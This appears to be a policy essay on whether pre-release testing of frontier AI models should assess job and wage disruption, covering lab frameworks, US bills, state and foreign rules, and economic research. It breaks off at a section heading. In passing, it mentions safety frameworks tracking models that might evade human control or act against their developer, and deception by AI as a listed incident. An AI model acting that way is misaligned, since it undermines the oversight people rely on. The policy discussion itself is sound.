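# Should pre-release assessments of AI models include economic disruption, and can they?

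## What pre-release assessment and economic disruption mean

Pre-release assessment is the testing and analysis of an AI model before outsiders get general access to it. The developer does most of this work, sometimes with help from hired specialists or a government body. It matters most for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems at the time. Testers look mainly for severe dangers, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, or a tendency to act outside the limits users set.

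Some researchers want assessors to also ask how a model will affect jobs and wages. Two authors writing for Brookings, a research institute in Washington, made that case in August 2023. As far as they knew, despite concern about jobs, labor demand was not part of the impact assessments that standards bodies and intergovernmental organizations were drafting, or of companies' "responsible AI" practices. They acknowledged that such predictions are difficult and uncertain, but thought this was not a good reason to avoid the question altogether.

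The question became more pressing on 13 July 2026, when more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates, signed the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). The four-sentence statement warns that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years and could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time. It lists large-scale job displacement among the risks and large gains in living standards among the opportunities, and calls on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study this transformation and build institutions for it now. Two days later, nearly 2,000 people had signed, from Paul Krugman on the left to Niall Ferguson and Tyler Cowen on the right, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026). The chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers,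 also signed (Fortune, 2026).

Axios attributed the broad agreement to a text that the organizers had kept "tight and vague", and the statement contains no call for assessing individual models. John Cochrane of Stanford's Hoover Institution objected that policymakers would be acting "before they have any idea what they're doing", and was glad that nobody had steered the development of the steam engine. The organizers agree with Cochrane that nobody can see far ahead, but disagree with him about what to do. One of them, Tom Cunningham, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, described the situation as "driving in the fog". Another, Anton Korinek, an economist on leave at Anthropic, argued that waiting for certainty means acting too late.

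### From a trained model to general access

Testing begins while the model is still in training. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, saves copies called snapshots and evaluates several of them. Its testers also use a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, because a refusal shows little about whether the model could have carried out a dangerous request. Other developers follow a similar pattern. The policies METR compared in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* provide for evaluations during training, before deployment and after it.

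Next, the developer's own staff start to use the model. This is a kind of release, since a model with access to company systems can do damage there. In early 2026, Anthropic saw signs that Claude Mythos Preview, then still in training, would be very strong, and for the first time it set aside 24 hours to review a model's behavior before employees could use it widely. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, also treats internal deployment as a separate stage between research and external deployment.

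Outside testers usually come in late. SecureBio, which tests models for biological misuse, got access to OpenAI's new flagship on 26 October, delivered preliminary findings four days later, received updated versions on 6 November and handed in its final report on 13 November (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). OpenAI released the model on 17 November. SecureBio found that an early variant, with the separate biological filters switched off, rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening. OpenAI then supplied a variant that refused every one. An economist who joined at the same point would have had eighteen days to produce a report, and if it forecast job losses, it is hard to see what OpenAI could change in response, short of making the model worse at the work.

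After a model is assessed, someone must decide whether to release it. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, company leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. OpenAI cannot release a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks, and at "Critical" it must also have safeguards in place during development. OpenAI was rewriting this framework in August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). A developer can also release a model to only some users. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to a small number of partners, for defensive cybersecurity, and noted that its written safety policy had not required this restriction, so a developer can evidently hold a model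 back for reasons its formal rules do not cover.

The developer publishes a system card with the model, reporting its tests, the risks it found and the safeguards it chose. OpenAI describes its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) as a report of the work done to understand and reduce the models' safety risks before deployment. The card for GPT-6.2 appeared on the day of release, as is normal, so the public reads the evidence after the company has acted on it. General access follows, which means anyone can open an account and other firms can build the model into their products.

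These documents have no separate section on economic effects. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers seven areas, from cyber risk to the model's own welfare. The part most relevant to the labor market is a group of tests on office, legal and other professional tasks. Anthropic rightly classes these as capability tests, because a score on legal work measures the model's ability and not its effect on lawyers.

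### What counts as economic disruption

Economic disruption means job loss, wage loss or blocked entry to work that arrives faster than workers and institutions can adjust. For example, if 3% of the people in a trade retire each year, the trade can shrink by 3% a year without dismissing anyone. If it shrinks by 30% in one year, people lose jobs while schools are still training newcomers and unemployment offices have no plan. Displacement is narrower and means a worker's loss of a job, or of hours, because a machine now does the work.

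Public debate often confuses disruption with several other things. If a new model can reconcile a company's accounts, that is a capability, and a test can establish it in an afternoon. If reconciling accounts and similar chores make up 60% of a bookkeeper's tasks, bookkeeping has high exposure, meaning that AI could speed up or perform a large share of its tasks, whether or not any firm has bought the software. Adoption begins when firms use the software in their daily business, and a firm may adopt it and keep every bookkeeper. Displacement begins when a firm cuts a bookkeeper's job or hours because the software does the work. Disruption occurs when this happens to many bookkeepers at once and they cannot find comparable work in time. A raw count of jobs lost also includes ordinary turnover, which happens every year as bookkeepers resign and retire and firms go bankrupt for reasons unrelated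 to AI.

Three harder cases test the definition. In the first, a model halves the time a task takes, but employment does not fall. Suppose ten legal assistants spend 40% of their week on drafting. Halving that time frees a fifth of their hours, so eight people could now do the old workload. If the firm takes on a quarter more work, all ten stay busy. The case then involves capability, exposure and adoption, but no disruption, provided that pay does not fall either. If the firm instead keeps all ten but cuts their hours, that is displacement, even though headcount has not changed.

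The second case is a slowdown in hiring without layoffs. An accounting firm of 1,000 people loses 100 a year to retirement and resignation and normally hires 100 graduates. This year it hires 40 because AI handles much of the junior work. Nobody has lost a job, so displacement in the strict sense is zero, and a government that counted only layoffs would miss the change. But 60 people who chose their degree years earlier have failed to get in. The definition of disruption should therefore include blocked entry as well as displacement. Blocked entry is hard to attribute to AI because a firm may also cut its graduate intake when interest rates rise or when it hired too many people the year before, and the three cases look alike from outside.

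The third case is a firm that loses a major customer, dismisses 2,000 people and tells investors that AI has made their jobs unnecessary. If the firm would have dismissed them anyway, AI displaced none of them. The workers still need help, and the sudden loss of 2,000 jobs may well be a disruption for the town. But the definition of disruption doesn't include a cause, and an assessment of AI has to establish one by comparing what happened with what would have happened without AI. Assessing a single model requires a stricter comparison. The model's marginal effect is the difference its release makes compared with a world that has only the models already available and those about to appear. When two rivals already sell models with nearly the same abilities, a third release may change very few jobs, even if AI as a whole is changing a great many.

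### Report, trigger and gate

An assessment can inform the public (a report), set off a policy that a government has prepared in advance (a trigger), or permit or forbid release (a gate). The Brookings paper proposed a report and a trigger, the two milder kinds. The report is a Job Impact Assessment, a checklist of signs that a system may help or harm workers, taken from guidelines that its authors had helped to write for the Partnership on AI. The trigger would be a "seed" basic income, very small at first, that would rise automatically if workers' share of national income fell.

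A forecast for an invented model, Tern, illustrates how much the use matters. Tern answers customer calls. Its assessors expect that a year after release, call-center employment will be 6% lower than it would have been without Tern, with a plausible range from zero to 15%.

If the forecast is used as a report, it goes into the system card with its range and method. A union, a state employment agency and a call-center operator each read it and draw their own conclusions. If the true figure turns out to be 1%, they will have worried too much and will trust the next forecast less.

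The forecast can be used as a trigger for spending. Under an existing law, a forecast above 5% releases extra money for retraining and wage insurance in places with many call centers. The forecast for Tern is above 5%, so the government starts paying. If the true figure is 1%, the government has wasted some of the money, but it can stop paying.

If the same 5% line is used as a gate, Tern cannot release the model. The plausible range lies on both sides of the line. A reader of the report could take that into account, but the regulator must either allow the release or block it. If the forecast was too high, Tern's customers needlessly go without a useful product. If it was right but a competitor launches a similar model two months later, the call-center workers lose their jobs anyway. Nobody finds out whether the forecast was right, because the release that would have tested it never took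 place.

A gate needs much more accurate forecasts than a report does. In an invented example, five of 100 releases would cause severe disruption. Forecasters flag four of those five, but they also wrongly flag 20% of the 95 harmless releases, so 19 of their 23 flags are false. If the forecasts are only reported, the result is 19 needless warnings, but if they are used as a gate, 19 harmless models are kept from the public in order to stop four damaging ones. For even half of the flags to be correct, the rate of false alarms would have to fall from 20% to about 4%. Someone who thinks the damage is grave enough might still accept the gate. But false alarms will outnumber true ones whenever severe disruption from a single release is rare and the forecast is only fairly good.

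Pre-release assessments of other risks can already delay or restrict a model's release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) announced that the model Astra had met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI had delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks to strengthen the safeguards, and planned to open advanced cyber work to a small group of testers first. The threshold concerns what the model can do, which experts could observe directly when Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. The same kind of trial isn't possible for economic disruption, because a laboratory has no labor market to run it on.

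The nearest thing to a forecast in current practice is OpenAI's deployment simulation, described in the GPT-5.6 card. The company took past conversations with the older GPT-5.5, had the new model rewrite the final reply in each, and counted the replies that broke its rules. It expected about 8.6 violations of its harassment policy per 100,000 turns. When it simulated GPT-5.5 and compared the result with that model's real traffic, the typical error was a factor of 1.2. That accuracy is impressive, but the method depends on a huge stock of real conversations to replay, and nobody can replay last year's hiring decisions with a different model. Even for conversations, OpenAI could not check the forecasts it had published for GPT-5.5, because its method had changed in the meantime.

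A trigger can sometimes work without a forecast. The Brookings basic income, for example, would respond to a measured fall in workers' share of income, though it would therefore take effect later. A gate on release needs a forecast because it applies before there is anything to measure.

Deciding whether pre-release assessments should include economic disruption therefore involves several choices. One is whether to assess it at all, which depends on whether a forecast for a single model can be good enough to justify the effort. Another is who should do the assessment. The developer knows the model best but earns money from its release. An outside contractor depends on the developer for access. The six companies that promised the White House they would hire external safety auditors by the end of 2026 did so voluntarily, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor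 model safety’*, noted that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A government body has less commercial interest but answers to politicians. In November 2026, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that staff at the US government's center for AI safety, formally an independent division of the Commerce Department, were reporting informally to the White House.

The remaining decision is what should be done in response to a finding, and people can combine their answers freely. One person might want the Labor Department to publish a forecast for every frontier model but oppose giving anyone the power to block a release. Another might think such forecasts are worthless but still want an income scheme that starts when wages fall. A third might want regulators to license models by their effect on jobs. Evidence that forecasts are too rough to justify blocking a release would seriously weaken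 the third position but hardly affect the other two.

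## What labs and governments assess now and what has been proposed

The leading US developers each have a safety policy listing the dangers for which they would hold back a model, and none of the lists includes harm to jobs or wages. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cyber, and self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research. Google DeepMind (2025) sets "critical capability levels" for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, AI research and models that might evade human control. Anthropic's policy deals mainly with chemical and biological weapons and with AI that could automate AI research or act against its developer.

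Companies change these lists. OpenAI dropped persuasion in the April 2025 revision, and five months later Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation, which is nearly the same risk. So a developer could choose to add an economic category.

OpenAI's criteria help explain why it has not. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a capability counts only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and immediate or irreversible. Large-scale job loss is plausible and could easily be severe. OpenAI's definition of severe harm includes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, and American workers earn more than $12 trillion a year in wages and salaries, so a 2% fall in total pay would cost them about $240 billion a year. But nobody has a test that measures a model's effect on employment before release. Job losses also tend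 to build up over months or years, which gives governments some time to respond. An economic category would probably fail on measurement and perhaps on immediacy too. That is a good reason not to make release depend on an economic assessment, but it doesn't justify leaving the subject out of a report.

OpenAI used to include economic impacts in its pre-release assessments. The system card for GPT-4, from March 2023, has a short section on them, alongside sections on weapons, privacy and cybersecurity. OpenAI warned that GPT-4 or its successors might automate some jobs and displace workers, and it expected effects even on work that takes years of training, such as legal services. It also cited research in which AI helped people with writing, coding and call-center work. The company planned to keep monitoring these effects through experiments on worker performance and surveys of users and firms.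 The section doesn't estimate how many jobs would be lost, in which occupations or by when, and nothing in it could have delayed the release. In October 2026 OpenAI promised to publish job-impact analysis, but this too would be a report rather than a condition for release.

OpenAI and Anthropic held back several models in late 2026, but neither company gave jobs as a reason. OpenAI delayed Astra over cybersecurity. It first warned on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out a Critical rating, and it released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). Later that month, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model is honest and stays within its instructions.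 Alignment is not one of OpenAI's three tracked categories, so in shelving the model the company went beyond its formal rules, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. At the end of November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new frontier models until the company's filters against misuse improve.

### Government review for safety

The US government has already kept AI models off the market. *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the government placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June 2026, which effectively withdrew them from sale, and then worked with the company on security before they became available again. Officials also worked closely with OpenAI before the July release of GPT-5.6. Congress had passed no law on releasing AI models when the government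 took these steps.

The executive order President Trump issued that month mainly concerned security. It gave federal agencies 30 and 60 day deadlines to improve their cyber defenses, according to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026). The order also led to a voluntary framework for developers of the most capable models, which the administration finished in early August but declined to publish, according to the Center for American Progress, a think tank. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether the framework contains economic criteria, though nothing the government has done under it suggests that it does. In September, six companies also signed a voluntary accord with Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026).

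Senators were meanwhile negotiating a bill on AI safety. *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Rozen, 2026) describes a draft under which the commerce secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and could send government auditors to test its products. Negotiators were also discussing a power to block models the government considers unsafe, which companies could challenge in federal court. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), developers would have to design products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks, and Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, spoke of biological and nuclear threats. The negotiators had published no text. If the bill left "harm" undefined, a future secretary could try to apply it to unemployment, but a company would have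 a strong argument in court that Congress had meant something else.

That bill may never become law. Trump suggested he would not sign new rules for AI, and by the end of September the talks had stalled, with no committee action possible before the November election (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). In October Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, released her own principles, which include a federal role in testing (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026).

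Outside groups pressing for a stronger law have not asked for economic review either. In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and many others sent Senate leaders a letter asking for binding safety standards set by government, mandatory independent audits and freedom for states to go further. One signatory, Economic Security Project Action, campaigns for guaranteed income and might have been expected to raise the issue of jobs. The groups called their list a minimum, so the fact that it omits employment doesn't prove they would oppose an economic assessment, but it suggests they consider one less important than preventing catastrophe.

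### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

One bill in the US Congress, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938), would bring labor markets into the testing of individual models. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced it in September 2025. Hawley's office listed labor protections among its concerns, along with national security and civil liberties, in *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025).

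The bill would create an evaluation program in the Department of Energy within 90 days of becoming law. Developers of any system trained with more than 10^26 computing operations would have to take part and, on request, hand over material such as the code, training data and model weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves). Nobody could deploy such a system without meeting both duties. The fine would be at least $1 million for each day of violation, with no maximum. "Deploy" means giving access to people outside the company, so a developer could still use an untested model internally.

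The program's first task is to collect data on how likely each system is to cause an "adverse AI incident". Most of the incidents in the definition are familiar from safety testing, such as loss of control, use as a weapon by an adversary, threats to critical infrastructure and deception by the AI. But the definition also includes "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets". The Energy Department would therefore have to estimate the chance that a given model will seriously damage labor markets, which is closer to a pre-release economic assessment than anything else proposed in Congress.

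Because the bill joins the three harms with "and", it could be read strictly to cover only incidents that cause all three. The sponsors probably meant each to count separately, since Hawley's office presented them that way. The word "incident" is a bigger problem. It suits a cyberattack, which has a date and a victim, better than a labor market that weakens over several years as thousands of firms hire slightly fewer people. The bill also does not define a "healthy" labor market or say how much erosion is "significant". Its testing instructions mention red teams, which attack a system to find its weaknesses, and methods at least as strong as real attempts to get around a model's safeguards. These methods can show whether a model will help with a crime, but not whether an insurer will stop hiring claims clerks.

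The bill also doesn't set a pass mark. Suppose the department tests Tern, the invented call-center model, and puts the chance of significant harm to labor markets at 40%. The department would give Tern's developer a formal report of the risks and recommend ways to reduce them. The developer could then release Tern unchanged, because the bill bans deployment for refusing to participate or supply information, not for poor test results. The text contains no safety criteria that a model must meet before release, although Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) described it as having them.

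The bill could still slow a release. It doesn't specify when a developer has participated enough, or how long the department may take over its tests. If officials held that participation lasts until testing ends, slow testing would delay a model even if no one had decided to block it. A blog on security regulation, Chemical Facility Security News (2025), called the bill a de facto regulatory scheme that was certain to turn into active regulation, and pointed out that it provides no new funding. The bill's text gives some support to that prediction. Within 360 days the department would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including recommended licensing requirements. The plan must evaluate whether the tested systems threaten economic competition, "including in labor markets". Congress could later use it to write a law requiring approval before release. An analyst at the Machine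 Intelligence Research Institute, which works on extinction risk from AI, welcomed the bill in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) as a foundation for preventing catastrophe, and saw only small problems with it.

The computing threshold is also a poor guide to economic effects, though it may be reasonable for dangers that appear only in the most capable systems. A smaller, cheaper model that reliably does one common office task could displace more people than a frontier model that few firms can afford, and the bill would not cover the smaller model.

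### Counting job losses after they happen

Other proposals in Congress would collect information about employers instead of models. In November 2025, Hawley and Mark Warner, a Democrat, announced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act. According to Warner's office (2025), it would require major companies and federal agencies to report layoffs and other job effects related to AI to the Department of Labor every quarter, and the department would publish the results. The reports would cover effects that had already happened, so they would require no forecast, but each company would have to decide which layoffs AI had caused. Managers would have reason to exaggerate the number if they wanted to impress investors, or to understate it if they feared bad publicity.

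The Workforce Transparency Act relies on voluntary reporting, which is easier for companies to accept but leaves out those with the most to hide. A third bill, the AI Workforce PREPARE Act, combines voluntary and mandatory reporting. Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced it in December 2025, and John Hickenlooper, a Democrat, supports it. Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026) described its main provisions. Federal surveys would ask how workplaces use AI, and the Labor Department would set up a research hub and track workers as they change jobs. Companies could voluntarily share data on their AI use, but employers would have to disclose whether AI was a factor in a mass layoff. The department would also develop benchmarks to measure which tasks AI could automate. Assessors could run such benchmarks on a new model before release, although the bill does not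 call for this.

At a Senate hearing on the bill in July 2026, Liya Palagashvili of the Mercatus Center, a think tank at George Mason University, testified that slower hiring explains the data on young workers in AI-exposed fields better than layoffs do. She added that some of the slowdown may have begun before the major generative models came out. She wanted the government to link business surveys to data on actual hiring and wages, so that researchers could compare firms that use AI with firms that do not. This would help researchers detect a drop in entry-level hiring far more than asking companies to explain their own layoffs would.

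*The Great American AI Act*, a discussion draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican in the House, goes further towards forecasting. It has sections on detailed employment forecasts for occupations sensitive to AI and on a prize competition for forecasters. It also covers disclosures in layoff notices and voluntary reports on the use of AI. Because the forecasts would be for occupations, they could account for every model on the market at once. That is easier than isolating the effect of one release, and probably more useful to a student choosing a career, but a developer would learn nothing from it about its next model.

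### State laws, Europe and China

State laws on frontier models deal with sudden disasters. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, from 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to report on each new frontier model when they release it. The law covers catastrophic risk, defined as a single incident that contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from control. A model could put a million people out of work without meeting this definition, because lost wages are not property damage and job losses spread over thousands of firms are not a single incident.

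New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, also focuses on severe incidents. New York separately asks employers who file notice of a mass layoff whether automation contributed, but this is not connected to its rules for developers. An Illinois law in force since January 2026 bars employers from using AI in ways that discriminate when they hire, promote or dismiss people. It would not stop an employer from replacing its whole staff with software, as long as the employer did so without discriminating.

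The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI (2026) published a *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to explain how its practices fit this code and the California law. The code's safety chapter requires developers of the most capable models to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The developer makes the initial assessment itself, and must find these risks acceptable before putting the model on the market. Employment is not among the four. Developers must also look for other large-scale risks, including risks to "society as a whole", which could include mass unemployment, but a company that left it out would be unlikely to break the code.

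China's government has explicitly called for the kind of assessment that American and European rules leave out. In August 2025 the State Council, the country's cabinet, issued the "AI Plus" plan to spread AI through the economy. The plan calls for stronger assessment of the employment risks of AI applications. It also aims to reduce the shock to employment by steering resources for innovation towards fields that can create many jobs. However, the plan is a statement of policy addressed to officials. It gives no method, does not tie the assessment to a model's release and sets no level of risk at which anyone must act. Since it refers to applications, an assessor would presumably study a hospital's or a factory's use of AI, about which much more is known than about a general model on the day it comes out.

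### The Partnership on AI's checklist

In 2023 the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include technology companies, universities and civil society groups, published a method for assessing a single system, the Job Impact Assessment Tool, as part of its guidelines on shared prosperity. This is the checklist that the Brookings paper recommended. It needs no economic model or employment data, so a developer could complete it in the few weeks between the end of training and release.

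The assessor begins with two lists of signals. Signals of opportunity include higher productivity for workers, new paid tasks, better access to work for people who have been shut out, and a system designed with the workers it affects. Signals of risk include the elimination of a job's core tasks, a shift of tasks to lower-paid or less secure jobs, closer monitoring, and fewer chances for beginners to learn from experienced colleagues. For each signal, the assessor records whether it applies and why. For Tern, "elimination of core tasks" clearly applies to agents who answer routine billing questions. Agents who handle complicated complaints might become more productive, because Tern could find the customer's records for them. If beginners learned the trade on routine calls, the signal about lost training also applies.

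Next, the assessor looks at who would gain and who would lose. Tern's benefits might go mainly to telephone companies and their customers, while the losses fall on agents in a few towns with little other work. The assessor then repeats the analysis for related markets. Competitors of Tern's customers may have to cut costs to keep up, and those customers may buy services from call centers abroad, whose workers would be easy to overlook. Finally, the developer uses the findings to change the product or plan help for the people at risk. Tern's developer could, for example, sell it first as an assistant for human agents, or require buyers to give staff early notice.

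The checklist produces a list of concerns rather than a prediction. "Core tasks eliminated" would apply equally to a product that displaced 200 people and to one that displaced 200,000. The checklist also reveals little about a model's marginal effect, since an assessor would tick nearly the same boxes whether or not rivals already sold software as good as Tern. It suits a product with a known purpose better than a general model, which customers will use in hundreds of occupations, often in ways the developer has not thought of. For these reasons, it can support a report on a model's effects but not a decision about whether to release the model. It is probably most useful for making developers think about particular workers while they can still change the product.

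### Anthropic's unemployment tiers

Anthropic's *Economic Policy Framework* (June 2026) recommends preparing different policies for different levels of disruption and using the unemployment rate as the main signal for moving between them. It does not forecast individual models, and it acknowledges that nobody can confidently predict what AI will be able to do even a few years ahead. The only part that would apply to developers immediately is a requirement that AI companies, including Anthropic, disclose how customers use their models and what happens to workers.

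The first tier applies at about 5% unemployment, when the overall figures look normal but workers may be changing jobs faster than they can adapt. Anthropic mainly recommends giving Americans investment accounts, possibly holding shares in AI companies. These have to start early because they need years to grow. It also proposes wage insurance, which tops up the pay of people who lose a job and take a lower-paid one, and tax credits for firms that move staff into new roles instead of dismissing them. Anthropic acknowledges that the evidence on several of these is mixed. Wage insurance did well in a US study but less well in Canada and Germany.

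The second tier begins at about 10% unemployment. In an American labor force of roughly 170 million, a rise from 5% to 10% means about 8.5 million more unemployed people. Anthropic would then support automatic extensions of unemployment insurance, and payments for basic needs when those benefits run out or when new entrants cannot find work. It would also support government regulations and incentives for firms to manage the pace of displacement, citing economic theory that favors slowing a technology when redistribution works badly. These rules would have to apply to the whole field, since a firm that slowed down alone would lose its market to competitors. A third tier covers unemployment above historical peaks. Anthropic does not yet advocate specific policies for it, but names taxes on AI use and a universal basic income among the candidates.

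The unemployment rate is easy to understand, and the government publishes it every month, which makes it harder to manipulate than a forecast. But it does not show why people are out of work. US unemployment reached 10% in October 2009, after the financial crisis, and almost 15% in April 2020, during the pandemic. Either rate alone would have put the country in the second tier, although AI had nothing to do with it. Extra unemployment benefits would still have been welcome, but limits on automation would have addressed the wrong cause. The rate also misses people who give up looking for work or who keep a job at lower pay. Anthropic recognizes this and wants governments to watch wages, labor force participation and workers' share of national income too, but it sets no thresholds for them.

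A model's release does not change which tier applies in this scheme. If Anthropic launched a system tomorrow that could do most office work, the first tier would still apply until enough people had lost their jobs to raise the national unemployment rate. The rules would then cover every company, so nobody would need to establish whose model was responsible. The framework leaves open whether managing the pace of displacement would mean limits on employers who dismiss staff or on developers who release models. If it meant limits on developers, Anthropic would be supporting something close to a release gate, but it would apply to the whole industry and only after the damage was visible.

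## The case for assessing economic disruption before release

Anthropic's tiers respond to job losses only once they show up in the unemployment rate. The argument for looking earlier, before a model comes out, has four premises:

1. Releasing a model can cause serious losses to workers whom an assessor could identify in advance, at least by occupation and region.
2. Markets and existing safety nets leave much of that loss uncompensated.
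3. Someone who knew about the loss beforehand could reduce it.
4. The developer is well placed to supply that knowledge.

Anyone who accepts all four premises has a good reason to want developers to look for economic disruption and publish what they find. The argument fails if any of them is false. For example, foreseeing a loss does little good if nobody can reduce it. The case for a power to delay or block the release needs a further premise, that waiting does more good than harm, and this is much harder to defend.

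### What workers stand to lose

Earlier waves of automation and trade hurt particular groups badly and for a long time. *Optimal Gradualism* (Lehr and Restrepo, 2024) cites two US estimates. The wages of people who held routine jobs in 1985, the kind machines can most easily take over, had fallen 16% by 2007 relative to those of similar workers in other occupations. The average worker in an industry exposed to Chinese imports lost the equivalent of half a year's pay between 1992 and 2007, compared with workers in unexposed industries.

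Losing a job still harms many people. Of the workers who lost a job between 2023 and 2025 after holding it for at least three years, nearly two-thirds were working again in January 2026 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Nearly two-thirds of long-tenured displaced workers were reemployed in January 2026*, 2026). But 17.0% of the men and 14.3% of the women had left the labor force, meaning they were neither working nor looking for work. Some had presumably retired by choice.

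Critics could object that AI has caused few of these losses so far. By January 2026, employers had cited AI for 79,449 announced job cuts since 2023, or 3% of all announced cuts, WorldatWork reported. That number may be too high, because investors seemed to be rewarding companies that talked about AI. By the end of October, the count had risen to 208,000, according to a Goldman Sachs figure that Fortune reported in December 2026. That is about one American worker in 800, but it leaves out people whom firms would have hired if not for AI.

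A more serious objection is that a single release may have little additional effect. The premise is therefore much more plausible for a model well ahead of its competitors than for the fifth model to reach the same level.

### Why much of the loss goes uncompensated

A loss to workers doesn't by itself show that anything has gone wrong. If a technology costs typists $1 billion and saves their customers $3 billion, the customers could compensate the typists and still gain. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications* points out that technological progress can always make everybody better off if markets are perfect and redistribution is costless. In practice, typists can't buy insurance against the automation of typing, and the customers don't compensate them. The Brookings paper similarly noted that an AI system's benefits often go to different communities from the ones that bear its costs.

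Unemployment insurance replaces part of workers' lost wages. But as Anthropic notes in its policy framework, many American states run it on old computer systems that buckled during the pandemic and took months to put emergency extensions in place. Families also cut their spending sharply when the benefits run out.

In *Inefficient Automation*, Beraja and Zorzi (2024) explain why firms may automate too fast even if we care only about efficiency and not equality. Displaced workers earn less for some years, then their earnings partly recover as they move into new occupations. They would like to borrow against that later income, but banks won't lend to them. A dollar today is therefore worth much more to them than the market interest rate implies, but firms use the market rate to plan their investments.

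Suppose an investment in automation lowers workers' incomes by $100 this year and raises incomes by $120 in five years. At 3% interest, the later $120 is worth about $104 today, so the investment looks worthwhile. But a displaced worker who is behind on the rent might give up $150 of future income for $100 now. For that worker, the investment isn't worthwhile, and the firm has no reason to take this into account.

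Beraja and Zorzi fitted their model to American data on occupations since 1980. The best policy in the model is a tax on automation that starts at about 5%, rises to 7% over a decade and disappears by about year 25. The tax increases the time needed to complete half the transition from 16 to 22 years. Workers in automated occupations gain the equivalent of 0.80% of their consumption, while other workers lose 0.19% and new generations lose 0.08%. Overall welfare rises by 0.20%, a modest gain for a six-year slowdown. The government could help workers in automated occupations just as much by paying them about $20,000 each, but that would cost far more than the United States budgets for its program for workers hurt by trade.

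Faster automation can also make it harder for displaced workers to find new work. *Too fast to adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) compares two scenarios in which machines eventually take over the same 35% of work. Adoption takes 14.6 years to go from 10% to 90% of its final level in the slower scenario, and 4.4 years in the faster one. Retraining programs and new employers can absorb only so many people a year, so faster adoption leaves more people waiting, and more of them give up. The share of displaced workers who leave the labor force for good is 8% in the slower scenario and 26% in the faster one.

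In the slower scenario, each additional person who loses a job at the peak costs society 2.51 years of average earnings. That person loses 1.22 years, and others lose 1.29 years because they wait longer. An employer that fully compensated everyone it dismissed would therefore cover only about half the loss. The result depends heavily on how many people the system can absorb, which nobody has measured. Doubling that capacity would reduce the loss to others from 1.29 years to 0.31.

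Faster adoption also has benefits in this model, and it is better overall if AI eventually raises productivity by more than 7.2%. Levy Yeyati compares this threshold with two scenarios based on OECD work, in which productivity rises by about 4.1% and 9.4%, so faster adoption is better in only the second. The model therefore gives a clear reason to expect more harm from rapid adoption, but doesn't establish that society should slow it down.

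*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) describes another cost that employers ignore, the lost spending of the people they dismiss. In a simple example, ten equal firms sell to the same workers. Each firm can save $10,000 by replacing one employee, who would then spend $30,000 less across the ten firms. A firm that does this alone loses only a tenth of that spending, $3,000, and gains $7,000 overall. If all ten do it, each saves $10,000 but loses $30,000 in sales, leaving both workers and owners worse off. The basic version of this theory assumes that owners don't spend their extra profits on the same firms' products. The effect weakens as more of that money returns to the firms through spending or investment.

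### Taxes and transfers instead

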